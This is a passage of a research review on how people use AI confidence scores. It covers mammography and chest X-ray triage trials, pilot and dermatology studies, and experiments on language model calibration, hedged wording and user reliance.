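In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two most accurate ones. Dvijotham and colleagues then fitted up to ten referral ranges directly to the test data, which gives a referral rule an unfair advantage, and still found almost no improvement for those two. Radiologists were not sufficiently better than these two systems on any group of X-rays that could be identified by score.

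A later Dutch simulation added a separate measure of the AI's certainty. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom and colleagues applied it to 41,469 old mammograms, with two radiologists reading any exam the AI was unsure about. Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%* reports about 38% less work for radiologists, with no change in recalls or cancers found.

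### Trials with radiologists at work

AITIC, a Spanish trial published in 2026, tested automatic clearing of low-risk mammograms with working radiologists. According to its abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, mammograms from 31,301 women went through two procedures in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every exam. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk exams and two radiologists read the rest with its support, which reduced their workload by 63.6%.

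OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI procedure and standard reading together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with the AI procedure and 24 only with standard reading. That gives totals of 228 for the AI procedure and 198 for standard reading. The AI procedure can't find a cancer in an exam that the AI clears, so all the extra cancers came from exams that radiologists read with AI support. The trial does not show that clearing exams improves detection.

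The trial does show the harm that confident errors can cause. Of the 24 cancers that the AI procedure missed, 11 were in exams the AI had cleared. Standard reading caught these 11 during the trial, but in a clinic that relied on the AI, nobody would have read those exams. The AI cleared about 20,000 exams, so it missed roughly one cancer per 1,800 cleared exams. A clinic that checked the AI by rereading a random sample of cleared exams would need a very large sample to notice if that rate doubled.

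MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, used the AI's score more cautiously. According to ecancer, one radiologist read low-risk exams and two read high-risk ones, so a person still saw every image. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. Radiologists in the AI group also had the AI's help in spotting cancers, so the trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of sorting exams by score.

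### Changes in the case mix and the workload

A confidence threshold that works in one clinic may not work in another. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, found that the share of X-rays AI systems handled alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because the studies drew on different patients. If harder cases bring lower scores, more of them go to people, which takes more staff time but is fairly safe. If scores stay high while accuracy falls, the share handled alone looks normal and nobody checks the extra errors.

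Even within AITIC, 9 of the 11 cancers in cleared exams were in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, although it made up only 45% of all exams, according to figures in ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. One threshold may not suit both kinds of image, though eleven cases are too few to be sure. Dvijotham and colleagues found that an AI trained elsewhere became less accurate at a new American site. After the researchers tuned CoDoC on 8,783 local exams, 139 of them with cancer, it still improved on both the AI and the radiologists there. A clinic without such records could not tune it this way.

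An AI also saves less time than the number of cases it takes over would suggest, because the cases left for people tend to be the slow ones. Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferral would cut the time people spend checking wildlife pictures from 302 hours a month to 3. But the 302 hours assume 10 seconds for every picture, and they say an easy picture takes 1 second. If the easy pictures are counted at 1 second each, people would have needed only about 33 hours without the AI. Verboom told RSNA News that researchers still need a trial, ideally a prospective one, to learn how much reading time the Dutch method would save.

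## Studies with professionals and working systems

Most of the experiments so far used online participants, who were paid a few cents an answer to judge strangers' incomes or coloured dots. Professionals such as radiologists and pilots have years of training and often have information about a case that the AI lacks. They may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes, but they may also trust their own judgement too much to use its confidence score well.

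### Pilots with a changing confidence display

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, reported an early success. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continuously updated confidence. According to slides hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association, the display also showed how the confidence had changed over time.

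Pilots who saw the system's confidence change had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated its accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. The other pilots had a figure for the system's overall reliability, so the benefit must come from information about the particular case. But a single score beside a finished answer does not give pilots the same reason to reconsider as a display that changes during an approach. Each group had only 15 pilots.

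In a related simulator study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew with one of two icing aids or with none. Accurate information helped them handle the ice, but with inaccurate information they did worse than pilots without an aid, so they had much to gain from knowing when to doubt it. The harm was especially large when the aid displayed instructions instead of a description of the ice.

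### Chest X-rays with and without AI probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version July 2023) provides the most detailed evidence about trained users. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. A registry entry for part of the project (Agarwal, 2023) lists its dates as January to May 2022.

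The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, which used only the patient's X-ray. For each condition, it gave the probability that the patient had it. This probability also works as a confidence score, since 5% means 95% confidence that the condition is absent, and 50% means that the condition is equally likely to be present or absent.

The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history, which included the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Radiologists used a slider to give their own probability for each condition, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The experiment had three designs.

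| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once, 15 under each combination of AI and history |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients under all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then again with it |

The first design rules out any memory of earlier readings. The other two show how the same radiologist judges the same X-ray with and without the AI.

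Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of each diagnosis by its agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

### Why an accurate AI did not help on average

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. But seeing its probabilities did not significantly improve their diagnoses on average, with or without the patient's history. Seeing the history brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's diagnosis.

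When radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own estimates were 18% closer to them. Seeing a probability improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when the AI was uncertain. A radiologist who knew how to read an uncertain probability could have kept her own estimate, so seeing it should not have made her diagnosis worse.

The AI also seemed to help radiologists who were unsure and harm those who were confident that a condition was absent. This evidence is weaker because the reading without the AI both determined each case's group and served as the baseline, so extreme readings could have moved closer to the average by chance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed how misleading this can be, using data from 140 of the same radiologists.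 Those with larger unaided errors appeared to gain more from the AI, but the relationship was no longer significant when the researchers measured errors and gains on separate cases.

Radiologists who saw the AI's answers always saw probabilities with them. The experiment therefore shows how professionals respond to advice with a score attached, but not how the score itself affects their response.

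### Underweighting and double counting

To explain the results, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own opinion. Their formula adds weights to the log-odds method of combining two opinions:

log-odds(final estimate) = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds(own estimate)

The own estimate is what the radiologist reported for the same X-ray without the AI. Setting both weights to 1 gives the correct answer if "AI's evidence" means only what the AI adds to what she already knows:

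AI's evidence = log-odds(correct probability given both opinions) − log-odds(own estimate)

Someone who treats the two opinions as independent uses a different quantity:

AI's evidence = log-odds(probability given the AI's opinion alone) − log-odds(base rate)

The researchers estimated the correct probability with a machine-learning model fitted to the panel's diagnoses. The version that assumes independence matched the radiologists' behaviour much better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. Radiologists thus gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and counted evidence from the shared X-ray twice.

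Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%. A calibrated AI outputs 30%, and 10% of patients have the disease.

1. If she treats the AI's opinion as independent, its evidence is −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35.
2. Her final log-odds are 0.26 × 1.35 + 0.88 × (−0.41) = −0.01, or about 50%.

Her estimate rose even though the AI's probability was lower than hers. She took 30% as a sign of disease because it is three times the base rate, but the AI's probability reflects the same shadow that she saw. If the AI usually gives more than 30% when such a shadow is disease, its 30% is evidence against disease, and her estimate should have fallen below 40%.

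Underweighting alone would not cause this error, because a person who underweights still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Here it makes the error smaller, since she would have reached 72% if she had given both terms full weight. Training radiologists to give the AI more weight could therefore make some diagnoses worse unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own information would shift the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. The radiologists' estimates are consistent with their making this assumption. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

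The researchers also considered whether fear of liability leads radiologists to revise their estimates only upwards. This can't fully explain the results, because the radiologists revised downwards when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. The weights are less certain than the basic results. They come from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without the AI, the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and b rises to 0.53 in a version of the model that accounts for the overlap.

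### Assigning each case to a radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's probability for each case to work out whether the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees that probability should decide it. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, showing radiologists its probability improved their diagnoses, but the AI alone was even more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its probability. Few cases were therefore best handled by a radiologist who could see the AI's probability. For cloudy areas in the lungs, under the best policy, the AI handles nearly all cases alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing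 the AI's probability. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would show them the probability in 79% of cases at a cost of $10,000 per miss.

No radiologist in the experiment worked under this policy, which is a form of confidence-based referral. Radiologists might draw conclusions from which cases they receive, as clinicians seemed to do from withheld scores in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The policy also treats each condition separately. A radiologist who has to read an X-ray for one finding still spends time on it even if the AI can settle the others, so the savings would probably be smaller than calculated.

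The recommendation depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring proposed either training people to reason better about probabilities or training AI systems to focus on information that people don't already use. The second approach would make it more reasonable to treat the AI's opinion as independent. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) examines the same three-way choice using readings from 159 of the radiologists.

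### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, so the average of roughly zero includes many who improved and many who got worse. Yu and colleagues tried to predict who would improve, using all 15 findings for which the AI gave probabilities. Years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would improve. The AI's errors mattered more, because inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate.

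Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and did find a pattern when he considered accuracy and calibration together. At a given level of calibration, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 percentage points less from the AI. At a given level of accuracy, those whose average confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained 0.49 points more. Martin also co-wrote the study by Caplin and colleagues that found the same pattern in volunteers.

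The two analyses are compatible. Without the adjustment for calibration, the association Martin found between accuracy and smaller gains was only half as large and just missed significance. His figures imply that accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated, with a correlation of about 0.7. Since good calibration went with larger gains, leaving either factor out of the analysis made the other's association with gains look weaker.

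The evidence for calibration is fragile, though. The association is significant in the full data (p = .026), but not in either of the first two designs alone or when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error. The average gain was only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.1% to 90.6%, on a measure that includes many rare findings. As in the volunteer study, the link with calibration is only an association.

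### Experience and faulty advice in skin diagnosis

Studies of skin cancer find a clearer benefit for less experienced clinicians. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), compared three forms of advice from an image classifier: a probability for each possible diagnosis, a grouping of the diagnoses into two classes, and retrieved similar images. The probabilities helped more than the similar images.

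Clinicians with good AI support were more accurate than clinicians or the AI alone, and the least experienced gained the most. But faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. HealthExec reports that the researchers concluded experts who are highly confident in their first diagnosis should ignore the AI or not use it, but this is good advice only for experts whose confidence is justified.

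In a newer study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians saw the probabilities from a model called PanDerm. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, with gains of 17% for the least competent, 12% for those in the middle and 6% for the most competent. PanDerm alone reached 81%, so the clinicians using it did not achieve complementary performance.

Neither study isolates the value of the probabilities, because less accurate clinicians also gain more by copying a more accurate AI. Differences in skill among qualified radiologists may be too small for this pattern to appear, which would explain why the chest X-ray results are less clear.

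Greater reliance can also lead to more false alarms. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, reports that with AI, generalists detected 92.5% of cancers instead of 64.6%, but the share of harmless lesions they classified correctly fell by 6.3%. Expert dermatologists detected only slightly more cancers with AI (86.3% instead of 84.2%), without more false alarms. All the underlying studies used selected images. *Man, Machine, or Both?* points out that a doctor in a clinic sees unselected lesions in imperfect light, and that some may look nothing like the images used to train the AI.

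Results from other kinds of imaging also vary. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, also a meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians still performed worse than senior ones when both used AI. Neither analysis tested confidence scores.

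### Systems in daily use

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive flags and 97% of its negative results. They rejected 30% of the positive flags at first but 12% by the second year.

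These are agreement rates, so they overstate the AI's influence. The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, that they stopped checking it carefully, or that the tool improved. The number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled, which may have left less time to question a flag. Patient mortality did not change. Reliance can vary widely even among users of the same working system, since some radiologists rejected half the flags while others accepted nearly all. The study covers yes-or-no flags, not confidence scores.

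Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied 51 gig drivers, who use their own cars to carry passengers or deliver food. An AI tool recommended when they should work and estimated what they would earn. Drivers saw one of four displays:

- average earnings for the week and for each hour
- average earnings for each day and hour
- a range for the week and for each hour, with low, average and high estimates
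- the same range with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average

The low and high estimates were the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings. They describe how much a driver's income might vary, not the probability that the recommended schedule is right, so they are not confidence scores.

The ranges increased trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to reduce it by making errors more visible. Trust and willingness to use the tool also depended on how accurate drivers thought its estimates were. A range may help because even a good estimate of average earnings will often be too high, while about eight in ten results should fall inside the range. Cautious wording and more detailed estimates made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little. With only about 13 drivers per display, the differences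 between displays are uncertain, and greater willingness to use the tool does not show that drivers earned more.

### How professionals differ from volunteers

The best-documented difference is that professionals can have information the AI lacks. Radiologists judged more accurately when they had the patient's history, which the AI did not have, and statistically combining their readings with the AI's probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Combining human and AI judgments could therefore improve on the AI, which may not have been possible in the income task. But the AI did not help radiologists more when they had the history, so having extra information was not enough.

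*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment that non-experts also responded too little to AI predictions. The main cause was overconfidence in their own judgement, not distrust of the AI. As in radiology, the best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident. It also showed people the AI's prediction in the other cases, which the best radiology policy did not, but this added negligible benefit.

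The effect of higher stakes is mostly unknown. In the radiology experiment, researchers randomly offered some participants a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. Participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had first diagnosed the same patients, which suggests that they took the task seriously. However, a bonus is a poor substitute for the risk of harming a patient. That risk was real in the hospital study, but researchers did not vary it.

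Feedback may explain why the pilots did so well, because a pilot soon notices when her response to ice isn't working, while a radiologist may never learn whether a doubtful shadow was disease. But the pilots also had a different kind of display and a different task, so this explanation too is only a suspicion. The hospital data could help test whether professionals learn from experience. Rejections should have fallen mainly for correct flags if radiologists learned which flags to trust, but for incorrect flags too if they merely became less careful.

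## Confidence scores beside language model answers

The AI systems in the hospital studies gave radiologists a probability or a yes-or-no flag. A language model answers in sentences, which can sound certain even when the score beside them is low. People tend to take a human advisor's confidence as a sign of competence, and they may treat fluent prose the same way.

### Where the score comes from

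Besides token probabilities and self-reported percentages, developers can use agreement among repeated samples as a confidence score. They put the same question to the model several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the score. If eight of ten answers name the same year, the score is 80%. This works without access to token probabilities, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. A wrong answer also gets a high score if the model repeats it every time.

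Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared token probabilities with self-reported ones on the same decisions. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and a model tries to pick it out from 24 similar pieces. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, chose the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. The researchers separately asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one.

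| Score for the chosen piece | Average score | Expected calibration error | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probability after rescaling | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Self-reported probability | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Rescaling here means dividing the model's raw values by 16.5 before the softmax. With two candidate tokens, that would turn 97% into 55%. The researchers needed the right answers to find this constant, whereas the self-reported probabilities were about right on average without correction. They were no better than the token probabilities at separating right from wrong placements, though. The paper's abstract reports that they were better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .41).

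The token probabilities also suggest that agreement among samples would have overstated the model's accuracy. A model that gives its chosen piece a probability of 97% would pick that piece in about 97 of 100 samples taken at that point, although it is right only about half the time. The samples would vary more if the model reasoned from scratch before each choice.

Self-reported percentages are often less accurate than in this task. The 2024 models that Sun and colleagues studied, for example, were overconfident. The percentages can also fail to reflect a whole class of errors. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with vaguer instructions and with more look-alike pieces. Vaguer instructions made the models less accurate and spread out their self-reported probabilities, as they should. Look-alike pieces lowered accuracy by 12 to 25 percentage points per step, but the probabilities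 spread out only about a fifth as much as with vaguer instructions. When GPT-4.1 switched to a different piece, it usually chose a look-alike and was almost as confident in it as in the first. The score would therefore give a user little warning when the model has mistaken one plausible thing for another.

For all three models, the spread of the self-reported probabilities predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66. The researchers had no token probabilities from GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 for comparison.

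### What readers infer from the text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well a model's text alone conveys its confidence to readers. The researchers recruited 301 Americans online and showed each of them 40 questions, each with a model's answer but no confidence score. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

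GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which newer models have long since surpassed, answered multiple-choice questions at levels from high school to professional exams. The researchers measured their confidence as the token probability of the chosen letter. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. To measure its confidence, the researchers gave it its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". This score does not depend on the exact wording of the answer.

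In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style.

| Model and questions | Discrimination of the model's confidence (AUROC) | Discrimination of readers' estimates (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. Readers' estimates were also much further from the models' real accuracy than the models' probabilities were, which they call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

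The choice of questions probably exaggerates both gaps. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly from low to high, which included more doubtful answers than an ordinary mix would. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them, so readers who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. The wide range also makes the model's confidence look more informative. But that range should have made the readers' task easier too, so it can't explain why they did so badly.

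### Longer answers and hedged answers

In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", or with similar phrases. The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

Readers' estimates closely followed the wording of the explanations, but also rose with their length. Longer explanations didn't help readers separate right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis favoured no real difference. In the planning study by Colombatto and colleagues, the same tendency to trust longer text may have raised people's confidence.

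Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why a model's text can sound surer than its probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. Also, once a model has written an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They set two cut-offs and kept only the ratings in which the wording fit. If the model's confidence was low, for example, they kept only ratings of the version that began "I am not sure". Both gaps were smaller in these ratings than in the first experiment for all three models.

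This is a simulation, since nobody used a system whose wording matched its confidence. The wording in the experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence, so participants who noticed had good reason to ignore it. People might respond more strongly to a system whose hedges they had learned to trust.

Matching the wording improved participants' estimates, but not the accuracy of the answers they chose themselves in the multiple-choice task. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. Choosing at random among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so participants did better than chance but worse than the model, even on its weaker answers.

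### Hedges on the right answers and on the wrong ones

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically reliable. Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which hedging did not improve accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report that first-person hedges did.

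A hedge that makes people doubt right and wrong answers equally can still raise accuracy if the hedged answers are worse than what people would otherwise choose. But it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears mainly on the wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues tested how much the placement of hedges matters by comparing two ways of placing them. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle task, in which the AI had chosen the right piece 36% of the time. Participants took the place of the person giving instructions and said whether they would accept each move.

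| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model's own probabilities were spread out | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

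With the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often just repeated the instruction, so "I placed the pink piece" could refer to several pieces. A precise description alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, because participants could compare it with what they had asked for.

Adding hedges to wrong moves brought a further drop of about the same size. With these hedges, participants did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers used the right answers to place hedges only on wrong moves, which no working system could do. Participants still accepted about a third of the hedged moves because they did not know that every hedge marked an error.

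The hedges based on the model's own probabilities worked much less well. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 11.5 points smaller with these hedges than with descriptions alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .14). If 36% of moves are right, participants would make the correct decision 54% of the time with the hedges and 56% without them. The paper warns that such hedges can do more harm than good, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

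These hedges were also close to random. Of the 42 moves they marked, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. The model's self-reported probabilities had an AUROC of 0.65 across the whole dataset but only 0.50 on the early, difficult exchanges used in this experiment. The experiment therefore tested hedges that carried almost no information, and hedges based on a moderately informative score might still help.

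### When users can check the answer

If users can look an answer up, a low score can prompt them to do so. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, studied this with shopping decisions where people had to find which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length. They ran the experiments in 2023 with models that are now very old.

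In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. Decisions took an average of 1.6 minutes with the tool and 3.4 minutes with the search engine. On four easy comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. On a fifth comparison, GPT-3.5 tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down, and people were right only 47% of the time with the tool, compared with 93% with the search engine. Nobody who received a wrong figure from the tool asked about it again.

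In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool built on GPT-3, for which the researchers could get token probabilities. For one group, the tool coloured each measurement in the answer green if its token probability was above 50% and red otherwise. Another group saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text. On the hard comparison, accuracy was 58% with both colours, 53% with red alone and 26% with plain text.

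Users with coloured marks did better largely because they asked follow-up questions. Among users who began the hard task by asking for the full comparison, 15 of the 31 with marks asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 without. On an easy task, only 5 of the 24 people with marks asked one. Unlike a single score for the whole answer, the marks would also show users which figure to check.

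The researchers designed the experiment so that checking helped. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the hard task, so a second query normally returned the right figures. The red marks also appeared where the model was likely to be wrong. Outside the experiment, a model might repeat its mistake, so users would often do better to check another source.

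A low confidence score is more useful when the user can check the answer. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the user would have a 35% chance alone. Without another source, she should follow the model despite the low score, so the score doesn't help her choose. If a few minutes with a search engine would give her a 93% chance, the score helps her decide which answers to spend that time on. If the model's answer was right after all, she loses a few minutes by checking, whereas without a way to check, the low score might lead her to abandon it.

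### Scores and explanations in a quiz tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel*, from May 2026, describes two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players worked with 16 AI systems. Entrants had built the systems on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each bonus question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a numeric confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

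The teams were right on 43% of these questions before they saw the AI's answers and on 82% afterwards. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59% of the time. Always choosing the better of the two AI teammates' answers would have given 78%, so the teams must have correctly answered some questions that both AI teammates got wrong.

The scores seem to have contributed little. One researcher watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Teams cited agreement between AI and other answers in 55% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35%, explanations in 4.4% and scores in 2.2%. Following the scores led to the right answer 52.3% of the time. If that figure comes only from decisions in which teams cited a score, it rests on about 30 cases at most, and its margin of error is about 17 points. But the study also reports that scores were hardly better than chance at identifying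 the right answer when people and AI disagreed.

Each system produced its scores in its own way, so a 90% from one did not mean the same as a 90% from another. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence and another answered nitrogen with 87%. A team that followed the higher score would have rejected the correct answer, nitrogen. Users could compare scores across systems only if someone had calibrated all the systems on the same questions.

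Explanation quality was more predictive than the confidence score, and teams abandoned wrong answers more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. One team correctly chose an answer with 80% confidence over one with 95% because the explanation for the 80% answer quoted the question.

However, the features that correlated with teams' choices were mostly different from those that correlated with correct answers. Quotations and wording similar to the question predicted which answers teams chose. Coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were better predictors of whether an answer was correct. The model may have known some of the answers, which would make its ratings look more predictive than a player's own reading could be. Only the use of specific evidence was among the best predictors of both teams' choices and correct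 answers.

Agreement between the two AI teammates had a stronger association with players' choices. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, and 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was right. The study also reports that teams sometimes abandoned right answers when both AIs agreed on a wrong one, so its claim that decisions based on AI agreement were always right can't hold in general.

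Over the tournament, teams became better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. The confidence scores may have become more useful to them as they got to know each system, but the study does not separate this effect from that of learning the systems' strengths.

### Numbers or words

None of these experiments compares a percentage with a phrase based on the same underlying score. Verbal hedges seem to have done better so far, since the number or bar made no reliable difference to accuracy in the studies by Sun, Villavicencio and their colleagues. But the hedges that worked best in the puzzle task were based on the correct answers, while the numbers came from the models. When Poelitz and colleagues based the same hedges on the model's probabilities, most of the benefit disappeared. The format therefore probably matters less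 than how well the signal tracks errors.

Replacing numbers with a few phrases can lose little information. Suppose a calibrated AI scores its answers 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% or 55%, with equal numbers of answers at each score. These scores have an AUROC of 0.71. If the AI instead says "I'm sure" for the top two scores, "I'm fairly sure" for the middle one and "I'm not sure" for the bottom two, the AUROC is 0.69.

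The greater risk is that people will read a phrase differently from how the developer meant it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time if it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" but 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's", although the two phrases mean much the same. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so chance may account for part of that gap. The experiment also used simulated answers.

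A percentage also lets users who know how to use it decide for themselves when to doubt an answer. With verbal phrases, the developer who chooses the wording sets the same threshold for everyone. With a percentage, a doctor can check any answer scored below 99%, while someone settling a bet can accept any answer above 50%.

A system can also state its confidence score in the text of the answer. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example of a first-person hedge. It warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with the system's actual users.
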